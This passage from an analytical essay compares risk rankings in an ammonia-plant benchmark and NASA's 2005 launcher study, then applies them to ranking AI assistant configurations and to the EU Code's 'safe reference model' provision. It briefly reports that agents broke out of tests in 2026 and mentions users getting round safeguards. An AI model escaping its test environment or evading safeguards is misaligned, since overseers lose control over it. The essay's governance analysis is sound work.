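The teams also interpreted "rupture" differently. For the refrigerated tank, some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner tank broke but the surrounding concrete wall held the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof failed. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculated risk.

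The teams did agree on one absolute finding, that the risk exceeded the Dutch limit. The project had invented a dense population around the plant to make differences between the teams easier to see. For an accident expected once in 100,000 years, the limit was 10 deaths, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000.

ASSURANCE measured agreement rather than accuracy because the plant had no accident record long enough to show which team was right. Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' answers. A team's error range can therefore understate how far another competent team's answer might be from its own.

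The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had also run an earlier benchmark on major chemical hazards, again at an ammonia store. The chemical company Solvay and the nuclear safety department of Vinçotte, an inspection company, took part to compare methods and data and to find out how large the uncertainties were and where they came from. The description of their work in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, gives these aims but no results, so it doesn't show whether the teams ranked the accidents in the same order.

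### NASA's ranking of seven launchers

In 2005 NASA had to choose a rocket to carry astronauts after the Space Shuttle retired. NASA's *Exploration Systems Architecture Study (ESAS) Final Report* sets out the results of a 90-day study of the options. This is much closer to the choice between A, B, C and D, because the analysts compared alternative designs for the same job. NASA's *Launch Vehicles and Earth Departure Stages*, a chapter of that report, gives these estimates for each launch:

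| Launcher | Mission fails | Crew dies |
|---|---|---|
| Four-segment Shuttle booster, one Shuttle main engine | 1 in 460 | 1 in 2,021 |
| Five-segment booster, one J-2S engine | 1 in 433 | 1 in 1,918 |
| Five-segment booster, four LR-85 engines | 1 in 182 | 1 in 1,429 |
| Delta IV Heavy with a new upper stage | 1 in 172 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Atlas V Heavy with a new upper stage | 1 in 149 | 1 in 957 |
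| Atlas with a new two-engine first stage | 1 in 134 | 1 in 939 |
| Atlas with a new five-engine first stage | 1 in 79 | 1 in 614 |

NASA chose the first design, partly because it also cost less to develop than the other Shuttle-derived designs and could use existing facilities. The order is the same in both columns.

The analysts had much better data than anyone has for AI. They started from the Space Shuttle Main Engine (SSME), which had run for more than a million seconds in tests. Specialists then compared each candidate engine with it, component by component, and raised or lowered the failure probabilities. Because the results depended so heavily on these judgements, NASA wrote that "relative rankings of the candidate engines against SSME were the real result".

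NASA also warned of a bias in this method. If a new engine lacks one of the Shuttle engine's pumps, it is easy to subtract that pump's risk, but it is harder to add the right amount for a component that nobody has built yet. The bias makes new engines look too safe, so it cannot explain why the design with the Shuttle engine ranked first.

### Parts that the launchers shared

The top three launchers all used a version of the Shuttle's solid-fuel booster, so an error in the basic booster data would affect all three in much the same way. Such an error could more easily change how they rank against the Atlas and Delta designs than how they rank against each other.

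One input for the five-segment version was doubtful because the analysts had no test data for it. The booster would burn a new propellant, and after talks with the manufacturer they halved the risk of one type of failure. This change hardly affected the result. The chance of catastrophic booster failure was 2.74 in 10,000 with the new propellant and 2.76 with the old one, compared with 2.72 for the four-segment booster. The order of the top three therefore depended almost entirely on their upper stages.

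The ranking of the two Atlas designs with new first stages is also fairly robust. Both used the same Russian engine, but one had two and the other had five. If every engine has to work, a failure is more likely with five engines than with two, whatever the failure rate of each, so only a difference elsewhere in the design could reverse the ranking.

Comparisons between designs with different parts are less certain. NASA expressed the uncertainty about a component's risk as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. It was 1.8 for the four-segment booster and 2.6 for the Shuttle engine. If each launcher's total risk had an error factor of 2, the logarithm of that risk would have a standard deviation of 0.42. By the earlier formula, the first launcher would then have an 85% chance of being safer than the Delta IV, even with no correlation between their risks. It would have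 only a 61% chance of being safer than the second launcher, even with a correlation of 0.9, because the two estimates differ by about 5%.

### The assumptions that could have changed the order

An escape system can save the crew when a launcher fails. Dividing one column of the table by the other gives the share of failures in which NASA expected the crew to die, which was about 23% for the first launcher and 16% for the Delta IV. If the first launcher's share had been above 42%, the Delta IV would have been safer for the crew, even though it would still have failed more often.

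*Risk and Reliability*, another chapter of NASA's report, lists crew escape among the ten main risks of the lunar programme. To analyse this risk properly, engineers would have needed detailed simulations of how the rocket breaks up and its fragments spread. Critics of the chosen design later argued that burning pieces of solid fuel could melt the capsule's parachutes.

Another main risk was starting the Shuttle engine in flight. On the Shuttle it started on the ground, and nobody had demonstrated an air start. NASA put the initial reliability of an air start at 70% and expected it to reach its long-term level within five flights. The 1 in 460 figure in the table must therefore describe the launcher after these early problems, not its first flight. The other designs would also have had early problems, so the table doesn't show which launcher would have been safest in early flights.

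*Risk and Reliability* states that the assessment "supported the designer's intuition" that a simple system made from mature parts was best. The intuition may well have been right, but a model's agreement with an intuition is weak evidence for the model when its builders share that intuition.

### Why flights never tested the ranking

None of the seven designs flew. Satellite Today's *Shuttle Launch Technology Still Favored for Human Spaceflight* (2006) already describes the four-segment booster as the original plan. By then, NASA had moved to a five-segment booster and a J-2 engine, close to the second-ranked design. The US government cancelled the programme in 2010, after one test flight with a dummy upper stage.

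NASA would have learned little about whether the ranking was right, even from a long series of flights. If the estimates were correct, the chance of completing 100 flights without losing a crew would have been 95% with the first launcher and 91% with the Delta IV. Records of failed engines and aborted missions would have accumulated faster, but they test parts of the model rather than its ranking of the launchers by risk of crew deaths.

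The designs were also at an early stage. *Probability of Loss of Crew Achievability Studies for NASA's Exploration Systems Development* notes that assessments like these usually cover the concept phase, when analysts know little more than the general idea of a mission. A ranking made then may help in choosing what to develop, but analysts need to repeat it when the design changes.

### What the Shuttle's own record shows

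The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights killed their crews, a rate of about 1 in 68. Before the first of these accidents, in 1986, estimates of the risk within NASA ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts recalculated the risk of the early flights and put it at roughly 1 in 10. The managers' figure was far too low, and even the engineers' figure was probably too low for the early flights.

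These totals do not rank the causes, so they cannot show whether NASA put the leading contributors in the right order. The Shuttle risk model of 2000, which supplied the booster and engine data for the launcher study, provides a little evidence. NASA used the model's results to illustrate that propulsion contributes heavily to a launcher's unreliability. The model left out engine failures that were not immediately catastrophic, and including them would have made propulsion look even more important.

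The next fatal accident, in 2003, began when foam from the external tank struck the wing of the orbiter Columbia; no engine or booster had failed. One accident cannot overturn the ranking, because lower-ranked causes also produce some accidents, but it shows that improving only the leading contributors would have left a fatal risk in place. By 2005 NASA was taking debris into account, and one reason it gave against mounting a crew capsule on the side of the tank was that debris could hit the capsule.

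### What carries over to AI

Engineers at the ammonia plant could look up how often a metre of pipe breaks. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for the assistant's output filters, and a rate measured on one filter may not apply to another. The assistant's failures also differ from ammonia leaks because people who want to misuse it will search for its weak points.

The second difference is that a company may change an assistant's base model, tools or filters every few months, whereas NASA changed its launcher within about a year of ranking it. If the company ranks A against B and then updates A's filter, the ranking no longer applies unless B's filter gets the same update. If A gains a new tool, the company needs a new estimate for A.

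AI also lacks the physical models that let the chemical teams calculate how far a gas would spread. Even with those models, the teams disagreed about which of two tank failures would spread gas further, because they didn't understand one step, evaporation from water. For the assistant, the equivalent uncertainty is how much its help increases a malicious user's chance of success. That uncertainty is a reason to expect disagreement about the order of B and D, which would give different kinds of help. It matters less for A and C, which give the same help to anyone who gets past the filters.

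Engineers can't burst a thousand ammonia tanks to count how often the concrete wall holds, but an AI company can run the same thousand dangerous requests through two filters in an afternoon. The company could use such tests to replace some of the weakest inputs to its risk model with measurements, at least for ordinary failures, though perhaps not for catastrophes.

It can also copy ASSURANCE by having separate teams assess the same configurations. The teams should first agree on exactly what each event means. A team that counted filter failures per answer for D but per project for A could rank D as safer for that reason alone.

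## How certain a ranking must be before it decides a choice

Two teams that define every event the same way can still recommend different configurations, because each team estimates a range for each configuration's risk and has to pick one figure from that range to rank. The company must then decide how sure it needs to be of the ranking before acting on it.

### Median, mean and upper percentile

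Suppose A's yearly risk has a median of 0.0002 and B's has a median of 0.00004, as before, but the company knows much less about B than about A. Both risks follow lognormal distributions. The standard deviation of the logarithm, $s$, is 1 for A and 2.5 for B, so A's 90% interval spans a factor of about 27 and B's a factor of about 3,700. A lognormal distribution with median $m$ has the mean

$$m\,e^{s^2/2}$$

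so a wide spread raises the mean far above the median.

| | A | B | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0002 | 0.00004 | B |
| Mean | 0.00033 | 0.00091 | A |
| 95th percentile | 0.0010 | 0.0024 | A |
| 99th percentile | 0.0020 | 0.013 | A |

If the two risks are uncorrelated, B is 73% likely to be safer, yet its mean is almost three times A's.

For a catastrophe, the mean is usually the right figure to rank, because it is the chance of a catastrophe this year given everything the company knows. If a thousand companies faced this choice, each with unrelated unknowns, they could expect about 0.9 catastrophes a year in total if all chose B and 0.3 if all chose A. The median doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how bad the worse half of the possibilities could be.

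The mean, however, depends most on the values the experts know least about. About 80% of B's mean comes from the highest 5% of its distribution. Removing the highest 5% of each distribution would reverse the order, with B's mean at 0.00019 and A's at 0.00026. B's distribution also gives a little weight to yearly probabilities above 1, which are impossible but supply about 6% of its mean. The company should therefore ask whether its experts believe in B's extreme values or whether the choice of curve produced them.

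An upper percentile shows how high the risk could plausibly be, so it is useful for checking the risk against a limit. If the company accepts at most a 5% chance that the true yearly risk exceeds 0.002, A passes and B fails. Signatories of the EU's Code must similarly add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for such things as tests that missed some of a model's abilities and safeguards that users get round. But percentiles are a poor way to choose between A and B, because the result depends on which percentile the company picks. B's risk is lower than A's at every percentile up to about the 86th and higher at every one above it.

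### How much confidence to require

A simpler example shows what different standards of proof demand. Suppose A's risk is 0.0002. B's is 0.00004 with probability 0.8, but there is a 0.2 chance that users will run so much of its code by hand that its risk is 0.0006. B's expected risk is

$$0.8 \times 0.00004 + 0.2 \times 0.0006 = 0.000152$$

A company that always chooses the configuration with the lower expected harm would choose B, however slight its confidence in the ranking. This rule doesn't require stronger evidence for choosing one configuration than for choosing the other, and if the probabilities are right, no other rule leads to less harm on average. However, it treats a probability of 0.8 the same whether it is well supported or a guess. If the true probability were 0.7, B's expected risk would be 0.000208 and A would be the better choice.

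A more cautious company might replace A with B only if B were at least 95% likely to be safer. It would keep A here, because B reaches only 80%. Whether 95% is a sensible threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If a wrong switch costs $L_1$ and wrongly staying costs $L_2$, switching is better on average when the probability that B is safer exceeds

$$\frac{L_1}{L_1 + L_2}$$

A wrong switch adds 0.0004 to the yearly risk, and wrongly staying with A forgoes a reduction of 0.00016, so the threshold for switching is 71%. Requiring 95% means treating a wrong switch as 19 times as bad as wrongly staying, when here it is 2.5 times as bad. The company might still have good reasons for a high threshold, such as a switch that would be hard to undo or a suspicion that its estimates favour B.

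The company could instead ask for proof that B is at most a stated margin worse than A. Medical researchers call this non-inferiority and use it to test whether a cheaper or gentler drug works about as well as the existing one. This test is suitable when the company wants B for some other reason, such as speed.

The table applies the three rules to four changes the company might make. The non-inferiority margin is 10%, and the company wants to be 95% sure that the new configuration stays within it.

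| Change | Lower expected risk | 95% likely to be safer | 95% likely to be at most 10% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, with the lognormal risks | Keep A | Keep A | Keep A |
| A to B, with B's risk 0.00004 or 0.0006 | Switch | Keep A | Keep A |
| A to C, if the second filter has a 50% chance of adding nothing | Switch | Keep A | Switch |
| B to C, with a 2% chance of a hidden fault in the base model | Keep B | Switch | Switch |

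The last row uses the earlier hidden-fault example. Both confidence-based rules select C, although its average risk is about twice B's. When a rare case dominates the risk, the company should also compare average risks.

A non-inferior system can also be dangerous if the system it replaces is dangerous. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often have to argue that an AI system is "no worse than baseline", even though nobody formally certified the human or automated system it replaces. Small losses can add up too. If a company replaces its assistant seven times and each version is 10% more dangerous than the last, every version passes, but the final one is almost twice as dangerous as the original. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this.

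Companies can test for non-inferiority directly where failures are common enough to count. Suppose the existing filter misses 0.5% of dangerous answers, and the company will accept a new filter that misses up to 0.75%. If the new filter is just as good as the old one, the company needs about 10,000 dangerous answers per filter for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new filter is within that limit.

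When the evidence is weak, both rules that require 95% confidence usually leave the existing configuration in place. If the company already offered B and required A to be 95% likely to be safer, the same evidence that led it to keep A would lead it to keep B. For catastrophic risks, there is a case for placing the burden of proof on the more capable configuration, whichever came first, so that the company would have to justify giving A its tools. The Code's preamble lends some support to this, since it stresses the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can yet assess completely. But if B is much less useful, making it the default may lead some scientists to move to an assistant with fewer safeguards.

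### What it is worth to find out first

The company may not have to decide on its present evidence. In the example with two possible risks for B, it could first find out how much code B's users run by hand. If the answer is reassuring, it offers B at a risk of 0.00004. If not, it offers A at 0.0002. The expected risk is then

$$0.8 \times 0.00004 + 0.2 \times 0.0002 = 0.000072$$

This is less than half of 0.000152, the expected risk of choosing B straight away. The difference, 0.00008 a year, is the value of the information. It is larger than the 0.000048 the company gains by choosing B over A on its present evidence.

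That value is the most a study can be worth. If a catastrophe would kill 1,000 people on average and the company would spend $10 million to prevent one death, perfect information would be worth $800,000 for each year the answer remained useful. An imperfect study that detected the dangerous case four times out of five and never raised a false alarm would leave an expected risk of 0.000088 and have 80% of the value of perfect information. If it detected the dangerous case only one time in ten, it would have 10%.

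The study itself might be dangerous, since agents broke out of tests in 2026. If testing added a one-off risk of 0.0001, the answer would have to remain useful for more than 15 months to justify that risk. A company that changes its base model every six months would do better with a safer study, such as a survey of its users.

Unless the company can wait for the study's results, it has to offer A or B in the meantime. B is the better choice for that period because it has the lower expected risk on present evidence. If the study takes six months, the expected risk over two years is 0.000184 with B offered during the study and 0.000208 with A. If the company skips the study and offers B throughout, the expected risk is 0.000304.

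Information about risk has no value for this choice if it couldn't change the choice. For example, if B's risk were 0.00015 in the bad case, B would be safer than A in both the good and bad cases. Partial rankings help by showing which pairs still need study.

### When the EU's Code treats a model as "similarly safe or safer"

Developers can use a comparison of this kind to avoid some of the Code's duties. The conditions are in the Code's text, which appears online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer compares its model with a "safe reference model" separately for each type of risk, so the model might qualify to avoid those duties for cyberattack risk but not for biological weapons risk.

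A model can serve as the reference only if:

- it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment, the developer judged its risk acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it;
- the developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, which the Code assumes for a developer's own models; and
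- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer has looked for risks and foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, whether of general ability or of abilities specific to that risk. The developer may disregard a negligible margin of error, and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
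- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

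If a model qualifies for a risk, the developer doesn't need independent outsiders to evaluate the model for that risk, or to give outside researchers free access to study that risk after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. The developer still has to send the AI Office a report explaining how the model meets the conditions. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the provision "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards.

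For such comparisons, the Code treats each version of a model separately. If the Code applies to all four and A has passed the full assessment, the company could therefore try to use A as the reference for the others. C would qualify easily because it has A's abilities and an extra filter. B would score no higher than A, but it might fail the first condition if the company foresees that scientists will run unmonitored code by hand. D would probably fail if it scored much higher than A in biology, even if it scored lower on everything else.

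### Whether the provision requires a risk model

No part of this comparison requires the developer to calculate a probability. The benchmark scores measure ability rather than risk, and the developer can argue the rest in words. The provision is in effect a non-inferiority test without a set margin, because the Code does not attach figures to "negligible", "material" or "sufficiently wide".

This lets a developer benefit from a weak test. Suppose a developer compares a new model with a reference model on 100 benchmark tasks and treats any difference that is not statistically significant as negligible. If their true success rates are 60% for the new model and 50% for the reference, the new model would still pass about 59% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, it would pass less than 1% of the time. The required safety margin should rule out this lenient reading, but the Code does not specify how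 many tasks are enough.

A risk model could help decide whether an increase is material. Suppose a new version of A scores two points higher in biology, and experts judge that this raises the chance of decisive help from 0.1 to 0.105. In the fault tree, A's total risk would rise from 0.0002 to 0.000205, or by 2.5%. The company and the AI Office could still disagree about whether a 2.5% increase is material, but they would have a specific figure to discuss.

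If configurations B and C both qualify against A, the provision also doesn't show whether B is safer than C. The reference may be a weak standard, because a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as one without having gone through the Code's assessment. However, the text seems to limit the gradual decline described above, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment has not completed it and so should not become the reference for the next model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

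### Who should build the model and who should check it

The provision creates a conflict of interest because the developer's own comparison can remove the outside evaluation that might have contradicted it. A similar problem arises whenever a company that ranks configurations prefers a particular answer.

Suppose the company wants to offer A because its customers like the tools. In the fault tree, A is five times as risky as B, but a few changes would make them look equal. The company could set the chance of decisive help at 0.055 for both, instead of 0.1 for A and 0.03 for B, and the risk of unauthorised action at 0.00003 for both, instead of 0.0001 for A and 0.00001 for B. Both totals would then be 0.000085. None of these changes is much larger than a factor of three, and experts may be unsure of such figures by a factor of ten.

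The company could also keep trying different versions of the model until it got the answer it wanted. If five defensible versions each have an independent 30% chance of ranking A first, the chance that at least one does is 83%. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns of such "risk hacking" if companies can choose how to quantify their own risks. The paper covers the Act's risk classes for AI systems rather than the Code, but the incentive is the same, since a lower risk brings lighter duties. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule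 requires them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them.

The problem is harder to spot when companies evaluate and report risk differently. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the AI Office has trouble comparing developers' evaluations of biological risk because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

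One partial remedy is to separate roles inside the company. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department, analyses how the Code divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Code presumes that a company meets its requirement to divide responsibility if, among other things, the executive in charge of monitoring and risk assessments has no responsibility for research or products. So the head of product, who wants to sell A, should not also run the model that compares A with B. The separation is limited because both executives may answer to the same chief executive and hold shares in the same company.

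Outside evaluators are more independent but know less. The Code requires independent evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, which may be hard for a firm hoping for repeat contracts. It also treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. That may be enough to test a filter, but SaferAI needed eight weeks just to collect human estimates for one cyberattack scenario.

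It therefore makes sense for the developer's staff to build the model and for someone else to check it. Lee and colleagues propose this division for safety cases, with government bodies or accredited third parties as the validators. Besides reviewing the arithmetic, the checkers should choose their own values for the few inputs that decide the ranking, such as B's risk from unauthorised action, and look for pathways missing from the model. Jackson and colleagues, however, treat who should build and validate risk models as an open question, and think it can't be separated from technical questions such as what evidence a model uses.

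A regulator can also demand the evidence. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models in late August 2026. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. Its capacity to do so depends on its staff, and in 2025 the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

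A company can make such checks easier by recording its choices before it runs the model. The record would state whether the company will rank by mean or median, which configuration is the default, what probability or margin it requires, and when testing will stop. For filter tests, the people who label the answers need not know which filter the company prefers. The company may still have good reason to change its plan, for instance if tests reveal a pathway nobody had considered, but it would have to explain the change to someone with no stake in the result.
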